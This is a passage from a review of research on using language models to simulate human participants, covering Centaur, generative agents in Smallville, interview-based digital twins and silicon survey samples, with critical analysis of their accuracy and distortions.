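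Binz and colleagues also tried to predict activity in each brain region from the numbers inside the model. In scans of 94 people doing the two-step task, Centaur's numbers gave better predictions than Llama's. In scans of five people reading sentences, Centaur's advantage was barely significant. Successful predictions show that the model's numbers carry information related to brain activity, but the model and the brain could still process that information very differently.

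### Choice histories as a shortcut

A person's choices in a long experiment can be partly predicted from their earlier choices. Someone who has pressed J six times in a row will probably press it again, whatever J stands for. A model can use this pattern to predict choices without using any information about the task, and several critics suspect that much of Centaur's success comes from doing so.

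Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, tested the task and the history of choices separately. Centaur still outperformed the established models when they removed the task, but fell behind in other tasks when they removed the history. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the four tasks that Centaur had predicted best. Centaur still beat the established models on all four when they removed the instructions or replaced them with a misleading order to always output the letter J. It beat the established models on two when they removed everything except the choices.

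Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions. Its failure to follow the order to output J is weak evidence for this. Binz and colleagues trained Centaur to predict people rather than to follow instructions, and the rest of the transcript shows a participant pressing other keys, so the best prediction is that this person will continue to do so. Removing the instructions is not decisive either, because a reader can largely work out the task from a transcript that records trees, key presses and points won.

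The result with choices alone raises more doubt about Centaur. Without any information about trees or points, it still beat the models that specialists had designed for two of the tasks. This may be partly because those models used the same parameters for everyone and so captured personal habits poorly. Even so, a good score on these tasks doesn't prove that Centaur uses information about the task. Centaur did significantly better with the full transcript than with any of Liu and Ding's altered versions, so it was making some use of the rest of the transcript.

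In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) measured how much such models rely on the stimuli and outcomes in a transcript. They trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101 in much the same way as Centaur and tested them on about 30 experiments. In the most useful condition, they replaced the stimuli and outcomes with generic wording but kept each transcript's layout and all the participant's choices. The models lost 75.7% of the information they had learned and their predictions fell below chance, which shows that they needed more than the layout and past choices.

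The exact percentage may be too high. A model that only lacks information can still score at chance by guessing, so a score below chance means that the models gave high probability to wrong answers, perhaps because the altered transcripts were unlike anything in their training. Even so, the result is hard to explain if the models' predictions did not depend on the task. In another test, Oh and Gobet shuffled the order of trials in two experiments. The predictions hardly changed where the trials were independent but did change where each trial depended on the participant's earlier responses.

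Using past choices is also reasonable, because Psych-101 does not record participants' ages or personalities, and earlier choices are the only evidence of what a particular participant is like. It becomes a problem when a researcher wants to try out an experiment before recruiting anyone, which is one use Binz and colleagues propose. The researcher then has only simulated choices to give the model, and any mistake in them affects the next prediction.

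### Human limits

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues tested Centaur for behaviour that no person could produce. It could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven, and they could prompt it to respond in 1 millisecond, according to *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), a news article from *Science*.

Centaur's performance on the digit memory test is a plain failure of prediction. The digits remain in the text that Centaur processes, so it can copy them without remembering them as a person would. A good model of people would predict that they soon lose track of the digits. The millisecond responses matter less, because Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on what people chose, not how fast they chose it. But both results count against the claim that Centaur covers any experiment a researcher can describe in words, since a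 digit memory test is among the easiest to describe.

### Prediction and explanation

In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues argue that even a more humanlike Centaur would not explain anything. Bowers told *Science* that a mechanical clock and a digital clock can show the same time but work in entirely different ways. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) describe Centaur as a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. They add that an early draft presented Centaur as the first true unified model of human cognition, a claim Binz and colleagues softened before publication. The published paper calls a predictive model a first step and leaves translating it into a theory to future research.

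Binz and colleagues used Centaur to check an explanation of people's choices in an existing experiment. Participants had chosen between two products, each rated positively or negatively by four experts of differing reliability. The researchers asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the choices. Its explanation was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert. As a formal model, this rule had an AIC of 181.7, compared with 72.5 for Centaur. AIC measures how badly a model fits, with a penalty for adjustable parameters, so lower is better. Centaur's lower score meant that the rule was missing something predictable in people's choices.

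They then inspected choices that Centaur had predicted well and the rule had not. In all of them, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings but the support of a more reliable expert. The researchers therefore replaced the either-or rule with a weighted average. Let σ be the weight on reliability, under which the four experts count for 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and let 1 − σ be the weight on simple counting, under which each expert counts for 1. If only the best expert likes product A and only the two worst like product B, then A scores 1 and B scores

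0.375σ + 2(1 − σ) = 2 − 1.625σ

A person with σ above about 0.62 leans towards A, even though B has more positive ratings. This revised rule had an AIC of 71.7, about as good as Centaur's, and a psychologist can see directly what it implies about people.

The example answers part of the criticism, because a model that explains nothing can still help researchers find what an explanation has missed. But the demonstration is small, and the researchers evaluated the revised rule on the same choices that had led them to it, so the rule needs testing on new participants. The method also depends on why Centaur predicts well. If Centaur had predicted those choices from a participant's habit of pressing a certain key, the researchers would have been looking in the expert ratings for a pattern that was not there.

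Oh and Gobet agree that models like Centaur are not theories of cognition, since the models specify no mechanism, but suggest using them to estimate how much of the behaviour in an experiment is predictable. If a fine-tuned model scores 0.50 and the best theory 0.60, where lower is better, the theory has room to improve. If both score 0.50, there may be nothing left to explain.

Their results support this use only for familiar experiments. On new participants in Psych-101, the eight models they could best compare scored between 0.509 and 0.537, similar to the score of a reproduction of Centaur at least five times larger than any of them. Such close scores suggest that the models had reached the limit of what is predictable, though the training method could also have limited them. On 18 unfamiliar experiments, the scores ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, and larger models did clearly better. Only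 three of the fourteen fine-tuned models beat an ordinary 14-billion-parameter model with no training on experiments there.

### Whose choices the model describes

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that anyone judging a fine-tuned model must examine its training data closely. Psych-101 draws on volunteers in experiments whose data were published and could be turned into text. Binz and colleagues acknowledge a strong bias towards WEIRD participants, despite including some cross-cultural studies. More data of this kind would do little to help. When Oh and Gobet repeatedly doubled the training data, their largest model's average score improved by 0.016, then 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008.

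The tasks also limit the model. A participant in a bandit task presses a key to win points in a game with fixed rules and little at stake. Centaur can learn how people play such games, but however accurate it is in the laboratory, that accuracy cannot establish external validity, such as whether people explore in the same way when choosing a career. A model trained on forced choices, such as those on the Moral Machine website, also cannot recover answers that participants had no way to give.

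### A larger collection and the effect of post-training

In May 2026 the group published Psych-201, a successor to Psych-101. Binz, Akata and colleagues describe it in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026). It contains 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 people. Researchers contributed their own experiments after a public call on social media. The collection covers more language tasks, moral judgements and economic games, as well as studies of children and cross-cultural comparisons. It also records details such as participants' age and nationality where available.

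The group used it to test the suspicion that post-training makes language models worse stand-ins for people. They compared openly released pretrained models from three families, Qwen, Llama and Olmo, with their post-trained counterparts. Each model predicted participants' responses from the same transcripts, and the researchers again measured the fit by negative log-likelihood. They expressed each difference as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the individual scores, and averaged it over the experiments.

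Post-training made the predictions worse in almost every comparison. The average effect was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for models trained to reason step by step and 0.07 for models trained to handle images. These effects are very small, since psychologists conventionally call an effect of 0.2 small. They were largest in experiments on language and reasoning. One plausible reason, which the paper suggests, is that developers train models to reason correctly, while people rely on rules of thumb and make mistakes.

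The gap for models trained to follow instructions has also widened, from 0.02 in the Qwen2 generation to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the pretrained versions became steadily better at predicting people.

Overconfidence is not the whole explanation for this result. Post-trained models often give less varied answers, which could lower their scores because the score penalizes misplaced confidence. But a model that had only become more confident would keep the same top-ranked answer and be right as often as before, whereas post-trained models were right less often. They may also do badly because a transcript does not look like a conversation with an assistant. When the researchers added the usual conversation format, the predictions became worse, so the format is a less likely cause, although predicting the next line of someone's transcript still differs from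 answering a survey question in a chat.

The 2026 paper also comes closest to a reply to Centaur's critics. The Centaur team had not answered Live Science's questions by the time it published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, an article on Liu and Ding's results. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who took part in neither study, told the outlet that four tasks were too few to refute the approach but enough to shift the burden of proof. In the new paper, Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on experiments in Psych-201 that it had not trained on, and found that it predicted people better, with an effect of 0.28. Further training on human choices can therefore make a model more like people. Because the test did not separate the task from the history of choices, it adds no evidence on the shortcut objection beyond Oh and Gobet's experiments.

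Binz and colleagues also put a description of the participant before the transcript, written as interview questions about age, gender, nationality, education and, where available, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire results. This made almost no difference to predictions for individuals, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02, even in studies where children of different ages are known to behave differently. But the transcripts already contained each participant's earlier choices, which may have provided most of the information the description could add. A description might help more when a model has no earlier choices to use.

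## Simulated towns and agents built from interviews

Centaur was trained on records of what people chose in games with fixed rules. Some researchers instead give a language model a description of a person and have it generate what that person would say or do next. A *generative agent* is a character simulated in this way that also has a stored memory.

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) placed 25 such characters in Smallville, an on-screen town resembling the computer game The Sims. The study used the ChatGPT of the time, which was far weaker than current models, but set off a wave of similar simulations. No character represents a real person. The researchers wrote a paragraph about each one, including details such as occupation, family and opinions of the neighbours, and the program generated the rest.

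### Memory, reflection and planning

A character's full history was too long for the language model to process at once, so the program gave each character a *memory stream*, a dated list of short sentences. Most of these were *observations*, such as "The refrigerator is empty". Whenever a character had to act or speak, the program selected some memories and put them in the prompt.

The program selected memories by adding up three scores. *Recency* was 0.995 to the power of the number of game hours since the program last retrieved the memory. *Importance* was a whole number from 1 to 10 that the language model assigned when the program stored the memory. Cleaning a room got 2, and asking someone out on a date got 8. *Relevance* was how close the memory was in meaning to the current situation. The program calculated this by turning each text into a long list of numbers and comparing the lists.

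The program then rescales each kind of score so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

scaled score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Suppose someone asks Isabella, who works in a café, about her plans for Valentine's Day, and she has only three memories. With invented scores, the calculation looks like this:

| Memory | Hours since retrieval | Importance | Relevance | Sum of scaled scores |
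|---|---|---|---|---|
| The refrigerator is empty | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 1.00 + 0 + 0 = 1.00 |
| Maria agreed to help decorate the café | 24 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.48 + 0.57 + 0.88 = 1.93 |
| Isabella wants to throw a party | 48 | 8 | 0.90 | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2.00 |

If the prompt has room for two memories, it will contain the party and Maria's offer but not the refrigerator, even though the refrigerator memory is the most recent. Two days of decay lower the party memory's raw recency score only from 1 to 0.79, but rescaling widens that gap to a full point. Retrieving a memory also restarts its decay, so the program is more likely to retrieve a memory it has just used.

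Characters gave shallow answers when their memories held only observations. When a researcher asked Klaus, a student, which acquaintance he would like to spend an hour with, he named Wolfgang, a neighbour he often passed but hardly knew. The program also needed *reflections*. Two or three times per game day, it gave the language model the character's 100 latest memories and asked which questions they could answer. It used those questions to retrieve more memories, asked the model what it could conclude from them, and stored the conclusions as new memories. With reflections, Klaus named Maria instead, because his memories included the conclusion that they were both devoted to research.

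*Planning* kept a character's day coherent. The model drafted the day in five to eight blocks, then divided these into hours and the hours into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. Without a plan, Klaus ate lunch at 12:00, 12:30 and 1:00, since lunch is plausible at each of those times. During the day, the program prompted the model to decide whether the character should change plans because of what it had just observed.

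### Believable characters

Park and colleagues tested the result by having 100 people watch replays of the characters' lives and rank answers to interview questions by how believable they were. The answers came from the full program, from versions without certain kinds of memory, and from paid workers who had watched a replay and answered in character. The researchers converted the rankings into ratings using a method similar to the one used for chess players. The full program scored 29.9, the version without reflection 26.9, the version with observations alone 25.6, the paid workers 23.0, and the version with no memory stream 21.2.

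The paper reports a difference of eight standard deviations between the best and worst versions. That figure exaggerates the effect because it is the difference divided by the uncertainty of the ratings, which shrinks as more people vote. The order of the versions is still clear.

The researchers also tracked how news of a Valentine's Day party spread through the town. At the start, only Isabella knew about it. Two game days later, 13 of the 25 characters knew, and the researchers traced each case to a conversation. Isabella had invited 12 characters, and five came. Three of the others said they had conflicting commitments, and four said they were interested but had made no plan to go. Over the same two days, the number of pairs who knew each other rose from about 50 to 222 of the 300 possible.

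None of this shows that real people would behave the same way. The observers had no real Klaus to compare with the simulated one, so they relied on their own ideas of how such a student would talk, and a well-written fictional character would pass the same test. If the model's training text contains a mistaken belief about people that the observers also hold, an answer based on that belief may even seem more believable than an accurate one. There is no human comparison for the spread of the invitation, so 13 out of 25 could be far too many or far too few.

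Park and colleagues claimed only that their characters were believable, and they reported several faults that came from the language model. One character said that her neighbour, Adam Smith, had written *Wealth of Nations*. Isabella rarely rejected a suggestion for her party, even a professional networking event, and gradually took on other characters' interests. The researchers suspected that post-training had made the characters too polite and cooperative. This could distort a simulated town more than a survey, because each character's politeness influences what the others do.

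### Interviews with 1,052 people

When an agent represents a living person, researchers can test its accuracy by asking both the same questions. A model of one particular person is called a *digital twin*. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built digital twins of 1,052 American adults, recruited with quotas for characteristics such as age, race, education and party.

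Each participant spoke for about two hours with an automated voice interviewer. It followed the script of an existing sociological project, which starts with the person's life story and later covers topics such as experiences of arrest, and it improvised follow-up questions. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and a personality questionnaire. They also played five economic games for real money and took part in five published experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

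To simulate a participant, the researchers put the interview transcript in a prompt and told a language model to imitate that person. The first version of the paper used GPT-4o. A later version used Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model from Anthropic, and added agents built from survey answers, alone or combined with interviews. The researchers always withheld the answer an agent had to predict.

People do not always give the same answer twice, so Park and colleagues compared each agent's accuracy with the participant's own consistency. If an agent matches 68% of a person's answers, and the person repeats 80% of them two weeks later, the agent's relative accuracy is

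0.68 / 0.80 = 85%

The first version of the paper reported a relative accuracy of 85% on the General Social Survey, and later work such as *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) still cites this figure.

A person's consistency is not the upper limit on a model's accuracy, so the 85% figure does not show that the agents are close to perfect copies. Suppose someone would answer yes to a question 89% of the time, and no otherwise. Two of their answers would agree 80% of the time (0.89² + 0.11²), but a model that always predicted yes would be right 89% of the time. Agreement of 68% would then be 85% of the person's consistency, but only 76% of the highest possible accuracy.

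A method can also have high relative accuracy without using any information about the individual. In the later version of the study, participants repeated 79.5% of their answers. The last column of this table shows how far each method gets from the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer (0%) to that level of consistency (100%).

| Method of prediction | Answers matched | Relative accuracy | Progress beyond the most common answer |
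|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographic labels | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |

Predicting the most common answer for everyone gives a relative accuracy of 75%. The interview raises this to 87%, an improvement of only about 12 percentage points. Demographic labels add almost nothing.

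A much shorter interview than two hours is enough for most of the improvement. The agents still matched 67.1% of answers when the researchers randomly removed 80% of each transcript. They matched 68.7% when bullet-point summaries replaced the transcripts, so the useful information is mainly in what people reported rather than how they spoke.

Some of the accuracy could come from answers that were already in the interview. To limit this, Park and colleagues checked all 54,694 pairings of survey and interview questions and removed 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview. The transcripts still contained explicit answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions, and enough information to infer the answers to about four in ten. For instance, a full-time student is unlikely to have a supervisor at work. Drawing such inferences is a legitimate use of an interview, but these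 figures suggest that accuracy will fall on subjects the interview did not cover.

A conventional statistical program that used participants' demographics and other survey answers matched 72.6% of answers, almost the same as the best agents. But it had to be trained on other participants' answers to the question it was predicting. The agents did not need those answers, so researchers can ask them questions that nobody has answered yet.

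### Choices for real money

The interviews did not help predict what people did in the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, agents built from demographic labels were off by 0.27 on average and agents built from interviews and surveys by 0.29. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice gave an error of 0.28. Participants' choices two weeks later differed from their first choices by 0.21.

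This fits the experiments with electric shocks, in which people kept far more money than others had said they would. An interview records what people say about themselves, so any difference between that and what they do carries over to the agent. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal people's values without showing how people act on them when money or reputation is at stake. Part of the failure could also come from the language model, since the agents' choices were closer than people's to maximising earnings.

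In the five published experiments, the best agents ranked the effects well by size but overestimated them by a median factor of 4.9. The number of participants a study needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so a researcher who planned a study around an agent's estimate that was 4.9 times too large would recruit only about 1/24 of the participants needed. Five experiments are too few to establish that agents usually get the ranking right.

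Three of the researchers have a financial interest in the method because they co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour. They founded it after the first analyses but before the later revisions. The interviews are not public, so outsiders cannot easily rebuild the agents.

### Digital twins in nineteen new studies

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested digital twins built from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of more than 2,000 Americans' answers to over 500 questions about their personality, reasoning and economic preferences. The researchers invited everyone back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 people took part in at least one. GPT-4.1 was then given each person's earlier answers and asked the same new questions. The studies covered subjects from hiring algorithms to misinformation and measured 164 outcomes.

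An earlier test of these twins had reported a relative accuracy of 88%. In the new studies, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers averaged only 0.20. If answers follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.20 means that the twins' answers put two randomly chosen people in the right order about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Peng and colleagues also measured accuracy by how close each twin's answer came to its person's, relative to the length of the scale. If the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answered 6, the twin was off by one step out of six, so its accuracy was 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748, and versions that received only 14 demographic facts averaged 0.746. The same model with no information about the person reached 0.734, and random answers reached 0.629. By this measure, hundreds of answers about a person improved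 the predictions very little. Those answers improved the correlation more, which was 0.145 with demographic facts alone.

The interview study reported much higher correlations, but Peng and colleagues point out that it calculated them differently. It calculated them across questions for each person, whereas Peng and colleagues calculated them across people for each question. A correlation across questions can be high even if the model doesn't distinguish between people. For example, most people describe themselves as more agreeable than neurotic, so if a model gave everyone the same typical personality, its answers would still correlate well with nearly everyone's.

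### How a twin can match averages but not individuals

Peng and colleagues give an example of two people with similar demographics who rate how little control they feel they have, one at 2 out of 7 and the other at 4. If their digital twins are given only the demographics, both may answer 3. The twins' average is exactly right and each is only one point off, but their answers don't show the difference between the two people.

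Twins with more personal information might answer 3 and 5. Each is still one point off, and the average is now too high, but the twins put the two people in the right order. Twins could also answer 4 and 2. The average and spread would then be exactly right, but each twin would have the other person's answer.

The right test depends on the purpose. A pollster needs an accurate average, while someone studying who is more likely to share false news needs to know how people rank relative to one another. In the 19 studies, the twins were weak on both. Their average answer differed from people's by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from surveying about ten people. Researchers can correct an average with a human sample, but this doesn't make each twin more like the person it represents.

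### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues found five patterns in the errors. The first is insufficient individuation. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes and were closer to those of the model with no personal information than to those of the people the twins represented.

The second is stereotyping, as the answers were closer still to those of twins that knew only a person's demographics. The third is representation bias, as twins were more accurate for people with more education and income, and for those with moderate political views and religious attendance.

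The twins' answers also showed what Peng and colleagues call ideological bias. They expressed more trust in other people than the human counterparts' answers did, were more accepting of hiring by algorithm and rated targeted advertising as less intrusive.

The last distortion is hyper-rationality. Twins knew facts that people did not, and they lacked some well-known irrational habits. People tend to stay with whatever option is preselected. The twins did this in a classic experiment, probably because the published result was in the model's training text, but not in a new experiment designed to show the same tendency. Success on a famous experiment is therefore weak evidence that a twin will behave like a person in a new one.

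The correlation is low partly because the 500 earlier answers do not contain much of what distinguishes people on these questions. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical program on the same personal data and up to 650 people's real answers to each new question, and its correlation still stayed below 0.29. Newer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did not beat GPT-4.1. Centaur did worse, possibly because it is built on an older Llama model or had not been trained on this format.

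In the later version of the interview study, Park and colleagues respond with similar tests of their own agents. Agents built from demographic labels matched a generic agent 75% of the time and the person 61%, which confirms the lack of individuation. Agents built from interviews and surveys matched the generic agent 64% of the time and the person 73%. They also agreed more with the person than with a demographic stereotype. Their answers had 87% of the spread of people's answers, compared with 70% for agents built from demographic labels. They were no less hyper-rational in the economic games.

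This shows that rich personal data can overcome some of the distortions, at least for survey questions about attitudes and circumstances. Park and colleagues did not test their agents on Peng's nineteen studies, which asked about less familiar matters. Their agents also used a newer model, and with GPT-4o some of the improvements were smaller. So it is unclear how much of the difference between the two papers comes from the interviews, the questions or the model.

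### Checking a simulated society

Researchers build simulated societies, such as Smallville, to see what happens when agents influence each other. Social scientists have built such *agent-based models* since the 1970s, usually with agents that follow simple rules instead of using a language model. In the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, for instance, residents move when too few of their neighbours resemble them.

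*Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 studies in which agents driven by language models interacted. Fifteen relied solely on subjective judgements to validate their simulations, such as people's ratings of how believable the agents seemed or the observation that the results resembled a well-known social pattern. Some had one language model judge another's output. About half made some objective comparison with outside evidence, such as Twitter posts or the results of human experiments.

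Even an objective comparison can test the wrong thing. If a simulation is meant to show how a social media algorithm affects its users, the researcher needs to know whether agents share posts and form connections as people do. Showing that the simulated posts read like real ones does not help much. One study in the review reproduced the herd effect, in which early likes or dislikes influence later reactions, but the effect was stronger among agents than among people.

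A match with known data is also less convincing when the researcher could adjust the simulation until it matched. Suppose a wrong simulation has a 5% chance of reproducing a known pattern by luck. If a researcher tries 20 independent versions, with different prompts or personalities, the chance that at least one will match is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

A researcher who reports only the version of a simulation that worked will appear to have strong evidence. A fairer test is to fix the simulation first and then compare it with data not used to design it.

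Different causes can also produce the same pattern. Simulated users may split into like-minded groups because they avoid disagreement, because the algorithm shows them only what they like, or because the language model is reproducing descriptions of echo chambers from its training data. All three simulations would match the known pattern, but they would give different predictions about what happens if the platform changes its algorithm.

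Repeated runs would at least show which results are due to chance, but Larooij and Törnberg found that most studies reported only one. Cost is part of the reason. They calculate that a simulation with 100 agents and 100,000 calls to a language model cost $5 at OpenAI's lowest price in June 2025, or $100 with GPT-4.1. Trying ten values for each of two settings, with ten runs per combination, takes 1,000 runs and so would have cost $5,000 or $100,000. (The review gives half a million dollars for the second figure, which seems to be an arithmetic slip.)

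Defenders of simple agent-based models have long argued that a model can be useful without being realistic. Schelling's model works as a thought experiment because anyone can follow how individual residents' moves add up to segregation. Larooij and Törnberg point out that this defence is hard to apply to agents driven by a language model, since nobody can trace why the model produced a particular action.

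A better defence is that a simulation only has to be accurate enough for its purpose. Park and colleagues proposed using the Smallville agents to rehearse difficult conversations and test designs for social platforms, alongside real people rather than in place of them. Larooij and Törnberg also think such simulations can help develop early theories and prototypes. If simulated users find a way to abuse a new forum, its designer can check whether real users might do the same, and a false alarm wastes only some time. But a simulation that shows no problems is much less informative, because agents as agreeable as Isabella may never start the arguments that real users would.

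## Survey respondents generated from demographic descriptions

Building a digital twin takes hours of a real person's time. It is much easier to give a language model a few facts about someone, such as age, sex, education and party, and have it answer a survey as that person might. Researchers who do this for a thousand descriptions get a *silicon sample*, a set of simulated survey answers.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) introduced the method and its name in *Out of One, Many*. They turned the characteristics of real participants in surveys of American voters into short first-person *backstories*, one per participant. In one, the speaker is a young, upper-class white man, a conservative and a strong Republican, who has to list four words that describe Democrats. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, continued the text with "Liberal", "Socialist", "Communist" and "Atheist".

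People who write on the internet are not representative of voters, and the backstories are meant to correct for this. The model supplies P(V | B), the probability of an answer V from a person with backstory B. A well-designed survey supplies P(B), the share of the population that fits each backstory. The estimated share of people who give answer V is then

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) P(B)

Suppose that 60% of young people and 30% of old people support a policy, and that young people wrote 80% of the training text. An estimate based on the text as a whole would be 54% support. If half the population is young, a silicon sample gives the correct figure, 45%, provided the model has learned the right percentage for each group. It will have learned the wrong percentage for young people if those who write hold different views from those who don't. Reweighting text by age or region has the same weakness.

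Argyle and colleagues set four conditions for trusting a model in this role. Its answers should pass for human ones, allow readers to infer the backstory it was given, follow naturally from that backstory, and show the same relationships between attitudes, characteristics and behaviour as human data.

### Early results with GPT-3

In the best-known test, GPT-3 completed a sentence about how each participant had voted for president. The table gives the Republican vote share in the silicon sample and among the real participants.

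| Election | Silicon sample | Real participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 39.1% | 40.4% |
| 2016 | 43.2% | 47.7% |
| 2020 | 47.2% | 41.2% |

Argyle and colleagues call these differences relatively small. But between 2016 and 2020 the Republican share fell by 6.5 points among the participants and rose by 4 points in the silicon sample, so a researcher using only GPT-3 would have got the direction of the change wrong. (GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, and the 2020 backstories left out two of the facts used earlier.)

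GPT-3 matched between 85% and 89% of individual votes, but the backstories included party and ideology, which mostly determine how Americans vote. It matched 97% of strong partisans' votes in each of the three elections, but guessing that they voted for their own party would be about as accurate. For independents who leaned towards neither party, it matched between 53% and 62%, not much better than chance.

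In another test, 2,873 people judged lists of words about the two parties. They thought 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's lists came from a human. They correctly guessed the writer's party for 60.1% of the human lists and 52.8% of GPT-3's, compared with 33% by chance.

Argyle and colleagues did not expect silicon samples to match individuals, and they limited their conclusions to American politics, which is covered unusually well on the internet. They proposed using the samples to try out questions and hypotheses before paying for human participants. The word-list study cost them $29.

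### Newer models

GPT-3 is now several generations old. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) tested a quick and a slow method of generating respondents with GPT 5.4, an OpenAI model from 2026. The quick method was at least as good as the slow one, but both samples still differed meaningfully from human samples.

*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* reports more encouraging figures for Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, two other 2026 models. The models were given the national result for a survey question and predicted how a group within the country, such as an age band, had answered. Their error, measured as the share of answers that would have to move to another option to match the real distribution, was between 3.7% and 3.9% on 2,145 results from recent surveys. Assuming that every group answered like the country as a whole gave an error of 5.1%, and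 assuming that each group differed from the country as much as it had in the previous survey gave 4.1%.

So these models capture some of how groups differ, but hardly more than the previous survey does. They also started from the real national result, an advantage most silicon samples lack. The paper's author founded the company that sells a simulation platform based on a rival model, and has not released that model or named its data sources. The Claude models beat the company's own model in this test, so commercial interest is unlikely to explain their good scores.

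### Too little variety

A silicon sample can have the right average and still misrepresent a population because its answers vary too little. Anthis and colleagues describe a game in which two players each name a number from 11 to 20 and receive that many points. A player whose number is exactly one below the other's gets 20 extra points. People's choices vary widely, with a median of 17, but language models almost always chose 19 or 20.

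Simulated survey answers also vary less than people's answers. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Chuyao Wang, 2026) simulated 685 people from each of 30 countries in the European Social Survey, giving models 20 facts about each person and asking 42 questions. In the better of two small open models, the answers had only 57% to 61% of the spread of people's answers.

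When simulated answers vary less than human ones, they can mislead researchers who measure effects in standard deviations, as psychologists usually do. Suppose two groups differ by 0.2 standard deviations in the human data. If a model reproduces the gap but only 60% of the spread, the effect appears to be 0.2 / 0.6, or about 0.33, standard deviations. A researcher who planned a study around that estimate would recruit about a third of the people needed.

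About 95% of the remaining variation between simulated people in the same country was random and changed from one run to the next. Within a country, the typical correlation between a person's answer and the simulated one was at most 0.028. An ordinary statistical model given five demographic facts reached 0.21, so the descriptions contained useful information that the language models barely used.

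Bisbee and colleagues reported in 2024 that simulated answers had too little variance. In a review of their work, Wang adds that the answers changed with the wording of the prompt and that regression coefficients differed from those in human data. A regression coefficient measures how much an attitude changes with, say, age when other characteristics stay the same. Researchers often run surveys to estimate such relationships, and the estimates can be wrong even when the average answers are accurate.

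### Where the variety goes

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) describe *flattening*, in which the simulated members of a group all give nearly the same answer and differences within the group, such as those between Black and white women, disappear. They argue that pretraining causes this by rewarding a model for the likelier continuation of a text, which discourages a range of answers.

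This explanation is incomplete. Pretraining uses the same score as Centaur's tests, −ln *p*, where lower is better, and a model gets the best average score by matching the real proportions. If 60% of women would answer yes to a question and 40% no, a model that assigns those probabilities averages 0.67, while one that assigns 95% to yes averages 1.23. An ideal text predictor would therefore preserve disagreement, at least among the people who wrote its training text.

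Post-training is a more likely cause, since it is meant to give a model one consistent manner. In *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans*, Moon, Kang and colleagues (2026) found that post-trained models predicted human conversations on Reddit considerably worse than their pretrained versions. They also argue that post-training removes unattractive traits, so everyone in the resulting population is above average.

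One proposed remedy is to use models that have only been pretrained and give them much longer backstories. Researchers had a pretrained model generate life stories by answering interview questions, then matched each real participant with the simulated person whose demographics were closest. They compared how the real and simulated people played money games. In one game, real American Democrats gave 0.66 more to a member of their own party than to a member of the other, and Republicans gave 0.65 more. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model given only demographic answers produced gaps of 1.66 and 0.26, respectively. When given a life story, it produced gaps of 0.72 and 0.73.

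Elsewhere, the long backstories did not always perform best, but they matched the gaps in the human responses more consistently than short descriptions did. The backstories are fictional, so they don't add information about the participant the way a real interview would. They may help because a long first-person account, unlike a list of demographic labels, resembles text that people write.

Researchers can also raise a model's *temperature*, which makes it produce unlikely words more often. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson found that this reduced flattening but did not remove it. A higher temperature adds random variation whether or not members of the group disagree.

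### An outsider's view of a group

People rarely mention their own identity when they write about something else. If a text mentions that someone is blind, a sighted person may well have written it. A model that answers as a blind person may therefore repeat what sighted people say about blind people.

To test this, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson recruited 3,200 participants and studied 16 identities. Some participants answered questions as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers then compared the answers of four models from 2023 with both sets of human answers, using six measures of similarity. The table shows how often the models were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations.

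| Identity in the prompt | Questions about life as a member of the group | Questions on subjects such as immigration |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 of 24 | 15 of 48 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 of 24 | 27 of 48 |
| Non-binary person | 16 of 24 | 32 of 48 |

In one answer about immigration, GPT-4 explained that it could not fully see pictures of crowds at the border. A blind person has little reason to mention blindness in such an answer, though a sighted person might expect it to come up. The result for white people probably has a different cause. The researchers suggest that white Americans rarely mention their own race, so much of the text that describes people as white comes from others.

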